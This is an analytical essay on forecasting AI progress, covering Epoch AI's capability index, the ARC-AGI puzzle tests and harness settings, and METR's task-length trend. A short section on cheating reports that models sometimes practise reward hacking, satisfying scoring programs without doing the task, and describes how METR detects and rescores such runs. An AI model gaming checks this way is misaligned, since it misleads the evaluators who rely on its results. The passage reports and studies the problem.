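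Supply has also grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cites a November 2026 analysis which found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, supply could meet a hundredfold increase in inference in three years, even with no gain in efficiency. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that demand will grow faster than supply and raise the price of the most capable models, while ordinary users move to smaller models that improve quickly.

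### What happened to the predicted slowdown

Ord was not the first to expect a slowdown. Wiggers (2025), in *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds*, reported in May 2025 that Epoch AI thought progress from reasoning models could slow within a year. Progress on Epoch AI's index did not slow, as the best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro a year later.

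From Ord's essay to the start of September 2026, the best score rose by 12 points, or about 14 a year, the same pace as before. This doesn't refute him, because pre-training began to improve again in February 2026 and must account for some of the rise. The months before February are a better test. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, OpenAI's base models were still no better than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.2 scored 3 points more than GPT-5, and the costlier Pro versions of the two models were 5 points apart. These gains roughly match the one further jump Ord had allowed for. Developers don't publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become as expensive as he predicted.

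His broader conclusion has held up less well. He assumed that pre-training had stalled and suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Pre-training recovered within months, though apparently more through better methods than more compute.

Even some people who expect AGI soon accept part of his argument. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post that gives a median estimate of three years to AGI, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

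Others drew much stronger conclusions from the same calculation. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, gives AGI less than one chance in a thousand by the end of 2032, partly because another million-fold increase in reinforcement learning is physically impossible. The post says users might not even notice the improvement from such an increase. But Ord's calculation equates it with a whole generation of GPT models, and users noticed the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The physical limit also counts against AGI only if there is no other way to improve models, and pre-training has since provided one. The post also asks why no language model had produced a correct and new idea in any science. If OpenAI's reports of solved open problems in mathematics are right, that objection was out of date in less than a year.

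### The faster index

Epoch AI set the scale of its Capabilities Index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that two straight lines fitted the best scores better than one. The record rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate lines for reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models, which gained 6. The reasoning line reaches 165.3 in early September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record-setting model.

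| Model | Release | Type | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

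If the record score had kept rising by 6 points a year after GPT-4.5, it would have reached Claude Fable 5's score in early 2029 instead of June 2026. On that reading, reasoning models brought the date forward by almost three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and tentatively attributed this to reasoning models.

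The timing doesn't quite fit, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and o1-preview came out later, on 12 September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same problem for METR's measure. The faster trend in that measure began months before o1-preview and includes several models that do not reason at length.

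The scores of the non-reasoning models suggest part of the answer, because their progress had already sped up. Their average gain of 6 points a year covers two very different years. From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the record hardly changed. Over the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11 points, nearly as fast as reasoning models' scores have risen since. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, so the record may have risen somewhat more in the first year than it appears, but the 11-point rise is well outside the margins of error.

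Reinforcement learning may still be the cause, since developers were using it before they marketed any models as reasoning models. The scores of Anthropic's three Sonnet models rose with hardly any change in the loss, and only the last was a reasoning model. Better data and larger models could also have contributed. The index shows only when scores rose, and too much changed in 2024 to identify the cause from the date.

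The significance of the acceleration also depends on the scale. *General capability*, a critique of such measures, compares the index to IQ: modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, and a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. It adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it works best on tasks a program can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Scores could therefore accelerate more than usefulness does.

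In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is more direct evidence about the sufficiency premise than the index is, but one round of tests is not enough to show how quickly models are approaching that standard.

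## ARC-AGI, a test built to show what scaling cannot do

The sufficiency premise holds that the improvements from scaling lead to general ability. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, questioned this in November 2019, shortly before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. He released a set of puzzles that most people find manageable, designed so that more training data would not help.

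### Skill bought with data

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. In people the two go together, because a strong chess player, for example, must have learned the game. But a machine can have skill without intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with rules and search that its programmers had built in, and neither the program nor the lessons from building it were much use outside similar games.

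Developers can make a system more skilled by building in more knowledge or supplying more data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that pairs situations with the right responses and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at coping with something unfamiliar. Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

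The core of his formal definition is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is the data it learns from, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from that data. A person who started with the same knowledge as the Dota 2 system and reached its level in ten years would be about 4,500 times as efficient as the system under the formula.

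*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that all of intelligence reduces to efficiency of this kind, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Forecasters don't need to settle the definition. If Chollet was right about deep learning, scaled-up models could still automate work for which plenty of examples exist, but they would struggle with research, which consists largely of problems nobody has solved before.

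### The puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is now known as ARC-AGI-1 and has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input into the output. In one puzzle, the input contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues across the grid and bounces off the obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, including choosing the size of the grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

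Several precautions make memorised answers useless. Every puzzle has its own rule, and people wrote most of the puzzles by hand, so there is no generating program to reverse-engineer. Chollet also kept 200 puzzles secret. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world, only knowledge that he considered close to innate, such as object persistence, symmetry and counting to about ten.

These measures keep a model from seeing the answers in advance, but they can't keep it from practising on similar puzzles. Chollet's ideal was a game that nobody could practise beforehand. The score also leaves out the bottom half of his formula, since a puzzle counts as solved whether the solver had seen ten puzzles like it or ten million. He also acknowledged that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that success on them predicted success at anything else.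 He speculated that a program that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he warned that this might be completely wrong.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

For years, ARC-AGI results fitted Chollet's argument. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4, released between the two, took more than fifty times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

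In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the test's $10,000 cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a genuine breakthrough, not merely brute force. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize to run the test and its competitions, so the foundation had no obvious reason to exaggerate o3's performance.

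o3's score was expensive. Willison (2024) reports in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the more expensive setting would have cost almost $2,900 a puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the first estimates were probably too low, and cites Toby Ord's observation that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to reach its best score.

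ARC Prize had a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, ready when o3 launched. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported at the time that the new set might reduce o3's score to below 30%, while a smart person would still get over 95%. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the leading reasoning models scored even lower, in single digits. The best entry in that year's competition, which tightly limited compute, reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, and ARC Prize did not award its grand prize.

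AI systems took a little over a year to reach high scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which only matched earlier records, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December, four competition teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

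### Very small networks

Some researchers tried small models instead of scaling. In mid-2025 the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text. It has two connected parts, one updating slowly and one quickly, which process a puzzle repeatedly before the network produces an answer. When ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported that her Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters, scored about 45% and 8% on the two tests' public puzzles. ARC Prize gave her work first place in its paper awards.

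These networks did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence than it first seemed that architecture matters more than size. When ARC Prize researchers replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score barely changed. Most of the gain came from letting the network revise its answer several times, training it on altered copies of the puzzles, and training it on the examples that accompany the test puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls such refinement loops, in which a system uses feedback to improve its solution to one puzzle step by step, the defining theme of the year.

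Later results agree with this analysis. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He says it equals both recursive models. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant claims a score of about 76% for a 75-million-parameter transformer that its researchers redesigned to preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Both scores are self-reported and were measured on the public puzzles.

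The same two transformers solved only about 7% and 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and they can only solve grid puzzles. By Chollet's standard, much of their skill comes from knowledge of the task that their developers built into the system. The results are evidence against the view that ARC-AGI-1 requires either great size or general intelligence, but they provide little evidence about whether a new architecture could replace scaling for broader abilities.

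### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 because its earlier tests had become too easy to prepare for. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing it, models can overfit to even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles once developers expand their training data to target them. The new version has 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning. Chollet had suggested an interactive format in 2019 as a more direct measure of learning.

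The scoring rewards players for learning in few moves. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a completed level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Only moves that change the game count as actions, and later levels have more weight. The score is therefore lower than the share of levels a model completes. At launch the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, and a revision in April put the best score at about 0.5%. Extra actions alone cannot explain such low scores, because ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as the human, and a level finished at that limit still earns 4%. A model that scores 0.5% can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels,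 by weight.

The scores then rose within months. The spring and early summer scores come from the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Astra's September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last three rows, from December, come from Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
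| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Alberto had said, half-jokingly, that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to saturate the test by the end of the year. Models run with their developers' own settings did saturate it by then.

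Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers also wrongly predicted that an AI might complete the games but would need many more actions than a person. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Decoder had described the original baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a stricter comparison. These figures count only moves within the game and leave out everything Astra learned in training, so Astra has not overtaken people by the 2019 definition.

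### What a harness does

To play a game, a language model needs software called a harness, which passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness lets it use its developer's features for managing memory. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record when it grows too long.

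In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official test had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. With that reasoning retained and long histories compressed, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software built for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if developers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

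Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 99.9%.

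The adapter result is fair, because the settings contain no information about the games, and a person playing them also remembers what they were thinking one move earlier. But a harness that people design for a particular game may not help with other games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written such software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness too. But forecasts of economic effects are about whole systems, and companies will use whatever software makes a model most useful, so the higher score, with the adapter, is more relevant to them.

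Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817. It covered at most the 110 games that are not public, so it cost at least $171 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A system can therefore match people in the number of actions it takes and still cost more than ten times as much per game.

### Scaling, new methods or practice

One reading is that scaling overcame a supposed limit. Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle ARC. He suggested a program that would combine hand-built basic operations into candidate solutions and check them against the examples. OpenAI instead built o3 from a large language model, and more compute raised its score by about five points for each tenfold increase between the two settings.

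The other reading is that Chollet was right about pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss after pre-training, yet they scored 5% and 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must account for nearly all of that difference, apart from whatever o3 gained from being trained on the public training puzzles. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet says that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, guided by the base model. He regards these chains as programs written in ordinary language, so on his account o3 resembles the approach he had proposed. The comparison is reasonable but also convenient for him, since almost any step-by-step reasoning could count as a program.

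For ARC-AGI-1, the second reading fits the evidence better. It does little to weaken most forecasts, because it undermines only those that rely on pre-training alone, and Aschenbrenner's, for example, did not. Nobody outside the companies can separate the causes of the 2026 results, because pre-training was improving again at the same time as reinforcement learning.

Training on similar games may also explain the higher scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on such games without seeing the hidden ones. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its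 first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. The evidence concerns one model and one small benchmark, and Astra's later scores may have other causes. Still, this kind of evidence is needed to assess Chollet's argument, because hidden puzzles from a familiar genre do not test what a model can do outside that genre.

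### Replacing each solved version

In 2019, Chollet anticipated the complaint that critics of AI raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. He argued that skill at a single task such as chess never shows that a machine is intelligent, because its developers may have supplied the intelligence. He made an exception for a task that consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. ARC was meant to be such a task, so by his argument, solving it should count for more than winning at chess.

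ARC Prize replies that the series was always going to change as AI improved. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this after Astra's result. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

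The reply is fair, within limits, because ARC Prize announced its position before the scores came in. It also separates two claims that sceptics often conflate. The first is that present methods cannot solve a particular set of puzzles, which is easy to refute, and developers have now done so three times, if the adapter counts. The second is that some gap remains. Solving more tests cannot refute this, since someone can always design another. It would become untenable only if designers could no longer find tasks that ordinary people do easily and AI does badly. The time each version lasted is some evidence on that point. The first lasted five years before o3's result, the second a little over one year, and the third less than six months with the adapter.

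Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. This may complicate the comparison with people, because most people rarely invent anything and a model could fail the test without falling short of an ordinary person. However, invention is closer to the ability that forecasts of automated science depend on, and the earlier versions have been a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter but was among the six models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

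## METR's task-length trend and the compute behind it

Puzzle scores are hard to translate into work, so METR, a non-profit evaluator, has tried to measure models in units of human labour instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon has doubled every few months for years, and many forecasters now extrapolate it rather than loss or compute. Their forecasts need the sufficiency premise because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and the continuation premise because compute was growing quickly while the horizon grew.

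### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, all of which a program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, each counted as taking eight hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies thirtyfold.

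Skilled professionals then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects only a little. METR had no successful times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

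$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half) and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/*β*, so it is much shorter than *h* when the curve is shallow.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model has a 95% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes, and a 17% chance on tasks that take a month. The last two figures are extrapolations, since METR has too few suitable tasks to measure very high success rates, and none that take a month.

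The horizon measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

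### The series to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models. The first four rows below come from that update, and the last three are later values from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
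|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours (0.5–1.8) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

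The new tasks changed both individual models' horizons and the recent trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Counting only models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

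In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

A harder problem to fix is that the tasks are nearly too short to measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the task lengths at the upper end of the scale are mostly estimates.

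In November, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, using much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, cites The Information for the main result, that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

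### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start being productive after about that long. They also drew on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that a system able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo was referring to tasks of every kind, but nearly all of METR's tasks are about software.

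Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

The date depends on the doubling time. The middle column below counts from May 2026, when METR drew its line at 16 hours. The last column shows when the 80% horizon would reach a month, which takes 7.2 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
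|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The 89-day rate holds only if the pace since 2024 lasts. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a similar short trend because it rested on seven models. The period since 2024 is also when developers expanded reinforcement learning from almost nothing, which by Ord's argument they can do cheaply only once. The four-month rate allows for a little slowing and is close to the 3.6 months reported in November. Seven months is the average since 2019, so using it means assuming that progress will immediately slow to its earlier pace.

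The table can be checked against November's figures. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and GPT-6 Astra reached it on its release in September 2026, two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring the horizon to 160 hours in April 2027. That date falls between those in the two faster rows.

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast shifts by only one doubling time. When METR left out its public tasks and adjusted for noise in the human times, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. At four months per doubling, the lower estimate delays the forecast date for a month-long horizon by less than five months.

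*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for tasks that people had failed. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Their times would then understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

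In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a month-long task horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Their forecast differs from the table mostly because the horizon has doubled faster since then. They warned that the interval left out their main sources of uncertainty, which were future changes in the trend and whether the tasks resemble real work.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

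Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized METR's graph soon after its publication. They argued that the time a person needs for a task is not a consistent measure of how hard it is for a machine, and that the 50% success threshold is arbitrary. METR concedes much of the first point, calling human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. Human time is still informative within METR's set of tasks, where the logarithm of a task's length accounts for 83% of the variation in the models' average success.

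METR defends its choice of 50% by arguing that the 80% horizon is shorter but grows at the same rate. That was true in 2025, when the doubling times were 207 and 204 days, but from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. The intervals are wide enough that this could be chance, and the fitting method exaggerates the gap, because a few surprising failures on very short tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The last column of the table above is still the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

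Another weakness of the human times is that they come from people new to the code. METR took five problems from one of its own software projects and gave them to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained the project. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case a maintainer needed 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

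If experienced employees are also 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors on long tasks, a model would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to complete what such an employee does in a month. With four-month doublings, the date would move from mid-2027 to between spring and late 2028. This range is uncertain because it is based on only five small problems, and the advantage of experience might be larger or smaller on a long project.

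METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work in ways unrelated to familiarity with the code. They don't involve other people or changing circumstances, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks on 16 such factors. Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict, but improved on them at about the same rate. If that pattern extends to ordinary jobs, messiness delays automation by a fixed number of doublings in task length. If models improve more slowly on messier work, the delay grows with time, and the trend is of little use for predicting when they will do most jobs. A program could score every task in the comparison, so the result covers only the less messy kinds of real work.

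The November update tested tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results. Such failures are to be expected, because reinforcement learning relies heavily on answers a program can check. One round of tests can't show whether the models' judgement, though weaker than their coding, is improving as fast. METR could find out by repeating the tests.

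In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that the gap is already widening. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. He attributes the difference to a selection effect, because evaluators need tasks that a program can mark, and those tasks are unusually clear-cut. He also credits METR with recognising the problem.

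Naam's evidence is more direct than METR's because it concerns work that somebody wanted done. But four months is a short period, and employees choose what to delegate. If they delegate vaguer problems as models improve, the measured success rate can stay flat. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to give each new model the same set of real tasks. For now, Naam's data are the best reason to doubt that a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would mean a month of useful work.

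#### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and change the scores where necessary. In the January update, METR also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

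These decisions can greatly affect the strongest models' horizons, because few tasks are long enough to test those models. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few of the eight-hour research problems, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed and Claude Opus 4.6 always solved. Because the problems were public, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said it hadn't, and METR found no sign of memorisation. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but a wrong decision about a handful of tasks could have changed the headline figure by hours.

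### If growth in compute slows

Developers' spending on compute grew exponentially over the same years as the time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower spending growth would affect the trend.

Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(A\,C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}\,E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, the horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. The second, a standard equation from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve. Researchers need compute *E* for experiments, and *b* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises, so steady improvement in algorithms requires steady growth in experimental compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at *λ*/*b* times the rate of *E*.

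If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the growth rate of the horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\right) g$$

where *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

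They estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*b*. With these numbers, ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stayed the same. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would lengthen it almost eightfold, because the experiments also produce better algorithms.

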